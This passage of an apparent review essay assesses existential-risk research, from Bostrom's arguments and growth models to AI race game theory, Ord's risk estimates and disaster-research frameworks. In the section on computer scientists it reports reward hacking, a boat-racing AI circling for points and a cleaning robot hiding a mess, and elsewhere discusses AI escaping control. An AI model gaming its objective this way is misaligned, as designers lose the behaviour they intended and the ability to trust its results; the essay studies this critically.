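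Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries. For the average survival time to be that long, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), Thorstad also objects to treating a tiny increase in humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years as a modest achievement. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long would require keeping the risk below about two in a million in every century.

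Thorstad's model is simple, and a constant risk is as much an assumption as a falling one. But he has shown that a large possible future does not by itself make risk reduction enormously valuable. Anyone defending that conclusion also needs reasons to believe that people could keep the danger extremely low for thousands of generations. Moral philosophy cannot provide those reasons, and historians and political scientists know more about how long institutions last.

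### Fanaticism

Many philosophers find the last steps of Bostrom's argument hard to accept even if the numbers are right. He suggests that one might prefer the tiniest reduction in existential risk to a guarantee of saving a billion lives. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, however good a guaranteed outcome is, some tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable.

Bostrom himself gave a well-known illustration in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him later. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the reward until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. If Pascal maximises expected value and his doubts don't grow as fast as the reward, he has to hand over the wallet. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom conceded that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems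 for theories that add up value.

Rejecting fanaticism also creates a problem. Swapping a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a million times as large looks like a good trade. After 20,000 trades of this kind, each multiplying the prize by a million and the probability by 0.999, you would have about two chances in a billion of winning an unimaginably large prize. If each trade was an improvement, this final gamble should be better than the benefit you started with.

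Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas use a chain like this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism must either refuse a trade somewhere along the chain, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. Hayden Wilkinson concludes in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that it is better to accept fanaticism.

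Existential-risk researchers can reply more practically that if the chance of catastrophe this century is anywhere near the 10–20% that Bostrom reported, the danger isn't remote, and governments can take it seriously without any theory of tiny probabilities. This is a good defence of public spending on large risks, but it does less to justify a donation that changes the total risk by one part in a billion, because the case for that donation still depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a huge future.

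Bostrom also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project that deserves our loyalty. Neither this view nor Ord's appeal to obligations between generations implies that a tiny reduction in existential risk outweighs a billion lives.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses a thought experiment to draw conclusions about policing and world government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and black balls are ones that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. He thinks we have avoided drawing a black ball through luck, and we have no way to put one back.

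Bostrom's example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep this secret for long, because other scientists would discover it. A ban on nuclear physics would make people wonder why, and governments could not collect all the glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects a few people would destroy cities.

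Bostrom's general hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve problems between states, and people have widely varied motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

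He considers four ways to make such a world safe:

- **Restricting technology.** Bostrom supports slowing particularly dangerous research, but thinks that a complete halt is unrealistic. It would also be an existential catastrophe by his own definition, because humanity would stagnate permanently.
- **Changing people's motives.** He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. We don't know whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands, and halving the number of attackers helps only if it takes them below the number required.
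- **Preventive policing.** States would watch people closely enough to stop almost any attempt at mass destruction.
- **Global governance.** A world body, or possibly one dominant state, would prevent countries from using or tolerating the technology.

Bostrom finds that only the last two together would protect against most of the dangers he describes. He illustrates policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software checks the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious behaviour.

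It would be unfair to read this as a simple proposal to put everyone under surveillance, because Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, warns that such powers could entrench a despotic regime, and gives no overall verdict. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a technology appears that would let one malicious person cause a pandemic that killed billions.

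However, Bostrom also argues that we may not be able to wait for such a technology to appear, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous discovery may come with little warning. He concludes that the hypothesis already gives us a reason to favour these powers, with a strength roughly proportional to its probability. The condition offers less protection than it seems to, because governments might have to act before anyone could check whether it holds. Political scientists who study emergency powers have evidence about what governments do in that position.

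In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts the urn as a device for philosophers but doubts that it describes real technology. Engineers usually build on existing or closely related inventions and test each step. Ćirković thinks researchers could map the connections between inventions and locate dangerous technologies in advance, much as a mechanic finds a fault without knowing every part of the car. Bostrom had allowed for some of this when he suggested that the balls might have textures hinting at their colour, and he wanted protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones.

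Ćirković also objects that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Totalitarian rule can radicalise people, so more surveillance might create more of the attackers it was meant to stop. He cites scholars of totalitarianism, but his main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. The objection is plausible, but neither the novel nor the urn metaphor can show how often repression has this effect. Finding that out would require studying people who turned to mass violence.

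The nuclear example shows that our institutions could not cope with certain imaginable technologies, but it provides little evidence about how likely those technologies are. Bostrom's suggestion that more than one person in a million may belong to the apocalyptic residual is also an empirical claim, and criminologists and terrorism researchers are better placed to assess it.

### Did conceptual work have to come first?

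The strongest reason for existential-risk research to begin with philosophy is that there was little evidence to study. Nobody has a dataset of technological civilisations that went extinct, and dangers from future inventions have left no record. Someone had to define the subject before others could collect evidence about it. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that support for the research could not grow until its conceptual foundations were in place.

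He also gave a reason to be wary of established disciplines. He feared that if more money arrived, too much of it would go to relatively minor risks that existing research communities could study with familiar methods. The larger dangers, which in his view included superintelligent machines, advanced nanotechnology, totalitarianism and synthetic biology, would lose out because they required a less convenient change of focus. On this view, a field started by disaster researchers might have studied what they could already measure.

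The early record gives this defence some support. In 2002 Bostrom described a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating machine to solve it. No such system existed to test at the time, but researchers now treat badly specified goals as a serious problem in AI. However, Bostrom put self-replicating nanotechnology at the top of his list of risks, and nobody has built the machines he feared. Speculation produced at least one fruitful idea, but there was no dependable way to tell in advance which idea that would be.

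Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, makes a more general case in *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (2019). As Beard and Hobson summarise it, the field needs to explore a wide range of hypotheses, but scientific incentives push researchers towards a few that already look likely. Someone who needs a publication or a grant has good reason to choose a safe question. Currie calls a science "well-adapted" when its incentives suit the problem it faces, and thinks existential-risk researchers need more freedom to explore.

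Currie's case for exploration is a good argument for tolerating speculation, but it doesn't favour philosophers in particular. A group that starts from the same definitions and thought experiments may speculate without exploring much. An anthropologist or a historian of technology could widen the range of hypotheses more than another philosopher who had read Parfit and Bostrom, so the argument also supports the critics who want more disciplines in the field.

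Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who come from literary studies and the humanities, object to the founding method from outside the analytic tradition. In *Calamity Theory* (2021), they criticise its mixture of utilitarian ethics, risk statistics and transhumanist hopes. They also argue that talk of "humanity" as a single potential victim hides that some communities and ways of life are in far more danger than others.

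Bostrom's texts partly support this. In 2002 he called the worst disasters to date, including the world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He added that they were tragic for the people affected, and his classification includes the destruction of a people, which he noted had happened to several Native American nations. In 2019 he described European ocean travel and weaponry as something like a black ball for Indigenous populations. His definitions nonetheless put these catastrophes outside the main subject.

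A defender can answer that a field devoted to extinction doesn't need to study every injustice, just as a specialist in one disease doesn't deny that others are serious. This answer works if inequality affects only who suffers most in a catastrophe. But if inequality also affects how far a disaster spreads or whether societies recover, researchers who leave it out may misjudge the risk of extinction.

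## What did economics, mathematics and computer science add?

After Thorstad's objection, defenders of risk reduction needed a reason to expect the danger to fall and stay low. Economists have offered one, based on how people's priorities change as they get richer. Mathematicians have shown how competitors can create a danger that none of them wants, and computer scientists have built systems that misbehave in ways philosophers had only imagined.

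### Can growth make humanity safer?

In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the "time of perils" an economic explanation: we may be advanced enough to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. He later reworked the idea with Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford. In the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) called *Existential Risk and Growth*, the main equation is:

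δ = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

The hazard rate, δ, is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the maximum people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, β measures how strongly these sacrifices reduce it, and *k* is a constant.

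In the illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume all they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep consumption constant and put the whole gain into safety, *x* halves and the hazard falls by half (2 × ¼ = ½).

A single planner chooses *x* each year to give people the best future, giving later years less weight. While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot and the planner sacrifices none of it for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich, another car or holiday adds little and they have far more to lose. The planner then spends more and more on safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

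The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. If γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely; otherwise, catastrophe is eventually certain.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, with γ at 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, humanity's chance of long-term survival from today is about 65%. The hazard is 0.1% a year now and peaks in about 25 years, but they chose their inputs partly to produce a clear peak, so its date isn't a forecast. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year. At that rate, reaching the one in ten million per century that Bostrom's billion-year future requires would take roughly 3,500 years. The planner would have to keep making the right choice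 throughout that time, while giving up nearly all potential consumption.

Faster growth helps in this model because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping growth would leave the hazard at 0.1% a year forever, so humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years.

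But perhaps the danger comes from inventing technologies, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from having them. If each draw from the urn carries the same risk no matter when it happens, speed doesn't change the total risk, and stopping is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth could then raise or lower the risk. In the abstract of a revised version (2025), they still conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive, provided that some risky technology already exists.

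### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks when a society should stop using an AI that brings both rapid growth and a danger of extinction. The simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, which became a journal article in 2024, gives a short rule. The society should continue until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ

Here *g* is the growth rate with AI, δ is again the yearly risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, *c*. For an average American, *v*(*c*) is about six, because official valuations put a year of life at around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000.

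Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction per year, so that *g*/δ is 10. If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that the society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would increase 55-fold, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. If γ is 2, the society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction over that time. If the risk is 2% per year, *g*/δ is only five, below the threshold of six, and the society should never start.

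Jones acknowledges that he made up the 1% and 2% figures. His model shows how much the answer depends on γ, whose value computer science cannot determine. The answer also depends on what benefits AI brings. In a second model, which has a single, immediate risk and again sets γ to 2, a society should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the limit rises to 29%.

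In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI anyway. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

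Jones then adjusts for how well the spending works. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. On those assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Across ten million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1%, although it is zero in a third of them. Because none of these figures count future generations, a government could justify large safety budgets without accepting longtermism or Bostrom's astronomical numbers.

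The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which nobody has measured. If it were a fifth of Jones's baseline figure, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### What a single planner hides

These models leave out governments that disagree and firms that profit from a risk while others bear it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this matters, because faster growth can reduce the chance of survival to zero if safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and do not respond to technology. They cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy on existential risk is far from optimal, and they call for research into why, which is largely a question about institutions.

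Jones's model also leaves out unequal harm, although its formula shows why this matters. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth only two and a half years' consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. If *g*/δ is five, that person would want to continue with AI while the average American would want to stop. The model has a single planner, so it doesn't represent this disagreement, and it doesn't guarantee that the poorer person would receive any of the growth.

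Jones also points out that his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, because each individual faces the same odds of dying. Parfit thought the difference between many people dying and everyone dying mattered enormously. So economists brought a different view of what makes extinction bad, as well as adding figures to the philosophers' argument.

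Modellers usually reply that they simplify on purpose. Jones says his aim is to show which economic forces matter, not to give an exact answer. This is a fair defence of a model used to show that a conclusion depends on γ, but a weaker one when someone wants to use the conclusion, because other simplifications can reverse it. For example, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives each unit of services the same weight however rich society becomes, which removes the effect that makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner buy more safety. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), note that other formulas could replace the hazard equation and that humanity might lose control gradually rather than in one event.

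### The race to build AI

The planner in the economists' models has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead studies what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The report, which became a journal article in 2016, uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Stuart Armstrong trained as a mathematician.

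Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

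Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. The leader would like to be careful, but if it chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and even that small chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.4. The rival could then catch up only by abandoning safety altogether, and would gain nothing by it. The chance of disaster is 60%.

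If enmity is instead 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. The rival gets 0.4 from letting the leader win (half of 0.8) and could get no more by cutting its own safety to 0.4 and winning. The chance of disaster falls to 20%, although neither team is any more skilled.

Averaging over all possible capabilities for two teams gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
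|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer or leaves its safety unchanged. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. Ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. Full openness is safer than private knowledge when skill counts for little and enmity is low, as in the last row, but more dangerous in the first two rows.

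Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. With μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, the chance rises from zero with two teams to 60% with five.

The model treats all teams alike, whether they are companies or countries. It has no regulator, no voters and no company that would lose customers after a small accident. It assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team and leaves out people outside the race. A commenter on *ai arms race*, a page of posts from the forum LessWrong, proposed adding a government regulator and suggested that teams might need some safety just to make an AI that works. Armstrong and colleagues also list refinements, including unequal enmity and uncertain information, but consider the simple version "enough to gain useful insights".

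The model shows that hostility can be dangerous even when nobody wants a disaster, but it cannot show whether any real competition has this structure or whether China is racing. It also treats hostility as fixed, whereas diplomats and historians would want to know what caused it and how leaders have reduced it before.

### How Ord reached one in six

Both the growth models and cost-benefit calculations need a figure for the risk. The best known is Ord's, from *The Precipice*, where he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He builds it from separate estimates:

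| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural risks, including asteroids and volcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |

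If these risks are independent, they combine to about 18%, close to one in six. The first five rows together contribute about a third of a percentage point, and they include the dangers with the longest scientific records, such as asteroids, whose orbits astronomers can track. Nearly all of the total comes from the last four rows, which Ord estimated mostly by judgement.

For AI, he started from what he took to be the expert view, that machines have about a one-in-two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. He then judged that nobody should be shocked if such machines took control of the future, because aligning them with human values seems so hard. His total of one in ten implies about a one-in-five chance of this second step. He rejected the more sceptical approach of starting with a tiny probability and raising it only for hard evidence.

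Ord warned that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Changing only the AI estimate by that factor would put the total anywhere from about 12% to 36%. He still defended using numbers, because a phrase such as "a serious risk" might mean 1% to one reader and 20% to another. This is a good reason to state the estimates as numbers, although they are still opinions rather than measurements.

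Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed how researchers estimate the probability of existential catastrophes in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. The methods include extrapolating from past events, adapting large scientific models, surveying experts and drawing fault trees, which break a catastrophe into the steps that would have to occur. Beard and his colleagues assessed each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, demands on researchers with few resources, and usefulness to policymakers. They found no single best method. They mainly criticised people in the field for often citing badly executed estimates when better ones were possible.

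The review appeared shortly before Ord's book, so it does not assess his table. By the review's categories, though, his AI figure is largely one person's informed opinion. A more rigorous method would make the reasoning easier to check, but specialists could still disagree widely, as forecasters do about nuclear war.

Ord's table also divides existential risk by hazard. War between great powers has no row, because he treats it as a "risk factor" that makes other catastrophes more likely. This sensibly avoids counting the same danger twice, but someone who reads only the table will see asteroids and not the breakdown of relations between states, and won't learn which populations would suffer first.

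### Computer scientists as authors and as evidence

For years, the people who wrote most about AI as an existential risk did not build AI systems. Computer scientists changed the field when they began to describe the danger as an engineering problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discusses a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it.

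They could also run experiments. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an AI that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game. The game awarded points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the AI found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

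Bostrom's story of the solar-system calculator describes the same kind of failure. The boat example shows that a system can pursue the goal it was given in ways its designers didn't want. It doesn't show that a more capable system could escape human control, or that such a failure would lead to extinction.

By 2020, computer scientists were writing about extinction directly. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that AI could become an existential threat without reaching human-level intelligence. To explain why people neglect such dangers, they quoted Jason Matheny's argument that extinction risks are market failures, because an individual who pays to reduce them sees no personal benefit. But their account of how firms and governments behave still came from outside computer science.

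Other researchers asked machine-learning specialists how dangerous they thought AI was. In the largest such survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 people who had published in leading AI venues. Jones reports that their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

These answers are good evidence that concern about extinction is not confined to philosophers, but much weaker evidence of the actual probability. Only about 15% of those invited took part. The respondents also gave very different dates for what sounds like nearly the same event. In aggregate, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2116. They answered in late 2023, so their forecasts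 are also old for such a fast-moving technology.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, but think people who know the technology can still offer useful information. That is reasonable for questions about what machines will soon be able to do. Estimating the chance of extinction also requires judging how companies will use those machines, how governments will react, and whether people could recover from a disaster. A career in machine learning provides little training in these.

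The surveys are also hard to use as a check on the field's arguments, because many AI researchers have read Bostrom or the technical papers that developed his concerns, and some wrote those papers. Ord then used the expert community's timelines in his own estimate, and Jones cites Grace and colleagues' survey as a reason to take the risk seriously. Agreement among a philosopher, an economist and several thousand computer scientists may therefore provide much less independent evidence than it seems to.

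## How would disaster researchers analyse a global catastrophe?

Disaster researchers would want to know why an earthquake can kill thousands of people in one country when another of the same strength kills almost nobody elsewhere. They would therefore find it strange to begin with a row for each danger, as Ord's table of risks does.

### Pressure and release

Many disaster researchers avoid the phrase "natural disaster". They argue that natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes become disasters only because of the conditions in which people live. *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003; first published 1994) builds a model around this claim. It defines vulnerability as how poorly placed people are to anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a hazard.

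In their pressure-and-release model, people are caught as if in a nutcracker. The hazard presses from one side and vulnerability from the other. Vulnerability builds up in three stages:

1. Root causes are the long-standing ways in which a society distributes power, land and wealth.
2. Dynamic pressures, such as rapid urban growth, debt or the decline of local institutions, turn root causes into particular dangers.
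3. Unsafe conditions are the dangers themselves, such as a weak house on a steep slope, or a family with no savings.

Since people can rarely weaken an earthquake, the "release" has to come from reducing people's vulnerability. An engineer can strengthen the house on the slope, but more poor families will build there next year if they still can't afford land anywhere else. Wisner and his co-authors therefore want governments to deal with the earlier stages too. The Institute of Development Studies' summary of the book describes disaster as a failure of mainstream development.

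The further back a researcher follows this chain, the harder it is to test. Unsafe conditions are much easier to check than inequality, which is somewhere in the history of almost any disaster but also of many places that have escaped disaster.

### The Bengal famine of 1943

The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known example of this kind of explanation in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He estimated that about three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, which officials had blamed on a shortage of rice. A cyclone had damaged the winter crop, and Japan's conquest of Burma had cut off imports. But Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine.

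Sen's explanation depends on entitlements, his term for the food a person can legally obtain by growing it, buying it or receiving it from others. Wartime spending pushed up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. If the price triples while a labourer's wage rises by a quarter, he can buy only about 42% as much rice as before, even if the shops are full. Farm labourers and fishermen died in large numbers. Sharecroppers, who were paid in rice, did better, and the authorities supplied many workers in Calcutta with cheap food.

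Official decisions also made things worse. Provinces restricted the rice trade with one another, and the colonial government, which feared a Japanese invasion, removed boats and rice stocks from coastal districts.

Some later researchers think Sen underestimated the shortage. The historian Mark Tauger argued that a fungal disease had ruined much of the 1942 crop and that the official harvest figures were unreliable. If he is right, the hazard mattered more than Sen believed. But a larger shortage would not explain why labourers starved while office workers in Calcutta had enough to eat.

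### A moderate eruption in the wrong place

Disaster researchers now often divide risk into four parts. The hazard is the damaging event, and exposure is who and what lies in its path. Vulnerability is how easily they are harmed, and response is the risk added by people's reaction, as when boats were removed in Bengal. Cremer and Kemp point out that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses all four.

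Volcanoes show how much this can change an analysis. Geologists rank eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), which runs from 0 to 8, with each step near the top meaning about ten times as much erupted material. Researchers who study global catastrophe have mostly looked at the largest eruptions, which can cool the climate and ruin harvests. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) is typical in concluding that an eruption of magnitude 7 would probably cause a global catastrophe and that one of magnitude 8 might end civilisation or even humanity.

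In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), Mani, Tzachor and Cole looked instead at eruptions of VEI 3 to 6. They identified seven "pinch points" where volcanoes capable of such eruptions lie close to infrastructure that much of the world depends on. One is northern Taiwan, where a single company makes over 90% of the most advanced computer chips. Another is the Strait of Malacca, which carries 40% of global trade.

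The Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines, is a good place to work through the four parts:

- **Hazard.** An eruption nearby could produce ash, a tsunami and underwater landslides.
- **Exposure.** At least 17 communications cables cross the strait, and it is an important shipping route.
- **Vulnerability.** One landslide can cut many cables at once. After an earthquake in 2006, landslides broke nine of them, and Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity. Eleven ships needed 49 days to finish the repairs.
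- **Response.** Closing the strait would protect crews, but would also hold up cargo and could delay the repair ships.

Repairs might not last, either. According to *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (2025), infrastructure can suffer new damage months or years after an eruption's peak.

The 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland shows how much of a disaster's cost can come from the response. The eruption measured only 4 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, but its ash drifted towards Europe and aviation authorities closed the airspace, which cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was a hundred times larger, yet cost about $740 million in 2021 prices. The ash over Europe destroyed very little, and most of the loss came from grounding aircraft. This was a reasonable precaution, because nobody had agreed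 how much ash a jet engine could safely take in.

The table compares this kind of event with a super-eruption.

| | Super-eruption (VEI 8) | Moderate eruption at a pinch point |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ash across a continent, and less sunlight worldwide | Local ash, mudflows, landslides or a tsunami |
| Exposure | Nearly everyone, through the food supply | Cables, ports, flight paths and factories |
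| Vulnerability | Small food reserves and few crops that grow in the cold | Few alternative routes or suppliers |
| Response | Hoarding, export bans or war over food | Closed airspace and shipping lanes |
| What people could do beforehand | Mainly prepare emergency food | Spread out the infrastructure and add spare capacity |

Mani and colleagues make a good case that the size of an eruption is a poor guide to the damage, but it is much less clear that a moderate one could cause a global catastrophe. They cite models in which a VEI 6 eruption of Mount Merapi in Indonesia costs the world economy up to $2.5 trillion over five years, and one of Mount Rainier in the United States up to $7.6 trillion. Both losses, and the $5 billion that the Icelandic eruption cost, are below the Oxford institute's 2008 threshold of $10 trillion, the lowest that anyone has proposed for a global catastrophe.

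When the paper came out, Lara Mani said the worry about colossal eruptions was valid, but she thought a catastrophe was more likely to come from smaller ones. A more recent study, *No Place to Hide* (2026), gives some support to each side. It finds that ash and other direct effects matter most for volcanoes capable of VEI 7 or 8, but treats an eruption's location as equally important.

The volcano paper also leaves out much of what interested Wisner and Sen. The vulnerable things it considers are mostly cables, ports and factories, and it measures harm as lost output. By that measure, a cancelled business flight can count for more than a labourer's missed meals. A researcher using the pressure-and-release model would also ask who lost work when trade stopped, and whether they could still afford to eat.

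### Boring apocalypses

Mani and her co-authors took their idea of vulnerability partly from three legal scholars. Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018, reprinted in 2024), proposed that existential-risk researchers adopt a formula from disaster research:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Disaster researchers treat risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Suppose a hypothetical disease has a 10% chance of breaking out this decade. If it did, 40% of a population would encounter it, and 5% of those people would die. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.2% of the population. Halving the death rate with better hospitals would reduce this figure as much as halving the chance of an outbreak.

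Existential-risk researchers had mostly looked for hazards terrible enough to destroy humanity by themselves. Liu and colleagues accept that such a hazard would be sufficient, but deny that it is necessary. If a society is fragile enough, a minor shock or a series of them might start its collapse. They call these slow, tangled routes to the end "boring apocalypses", and sort the weaknesses behind them partly by the categories lawyers use for blame:

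| Vulnerability | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Being human, here and now | People need a constant supply of food, water and air |
| Passive | Omission | Nobody has built a system to deflect asteroids |
| Active | Negligence | Centralised power grids could fail in a solar storm |
| Intended | Deliberate choice | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false |

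Governments can act on the last three rows as well as on preventing the hazard. Liu and colleagues worry that an easy technical fix, such as faster vaccine production, could give politicians an excuse to neglect the rest. Humanity might then defeat a pandemic but succumb to social strife or ecological collapse a few decades later.

The categories are not always easy to apply. Liu and colleagues count centralised power grids as a vulnerability but suggest that global energy markets might be an exposure. A more serious problem is that their evidence for the final step, from collapse to extinction, comes from histories of past societies. Archaeologists now describe those collapses in very different ways, and in every case people elsewhere survived. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) argues more narrowly that most of the risks it reviews could cause a global catastrophe but probably not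 extinction on their own, so combinations of them deserve attention. This is a good reason to study fragile societies, but it does not show how often a combination would cause extinction.

### Systems, spread and failure

In the same year, Avin, Wintle and colleagues at the Cambridge centre, including Martin Rees, published another framework. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018) breaks each catastrophe into three components: a critical system that fails, a way for the failure to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. In its example, nobody can deflect an asteroid (the failed prevention), the impact throws up dust that circles the planet (the spread), and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply (the critical system).

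They applied the first two components to eight scenarios and found that quite different hazards can cause damage in the same way. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause mass starvation. Someone who studies each hazard separately might invest in asteroid defence or disarmament and overlook emergency food, which would help in all three cases.

For the third component, Avin and colleagues drew on the Sendai Framework, a disaster-reduction agreement that 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. They also drew on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were supposed to promote it too. They wanted psychologists, lawyers and political scientists to help explain such failures.

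However, they did not add prevention failures to their table of scenarios, because each scenario would have split into too many versions. For example, a pandemic that begins because a government neglected animal health calls for different policies from one that begins with a laboratory leak. The omission is understandable in a short paper, but it left the part closest to disaster research the least developed.

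### Cremer and Kemp's charge

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp found that other researchers had barely applied either framework, and that neither took proper account of response. They argue that the techno-utopian approach "equates risk with hazard" and ignores what other fields have learned about assessing risk.

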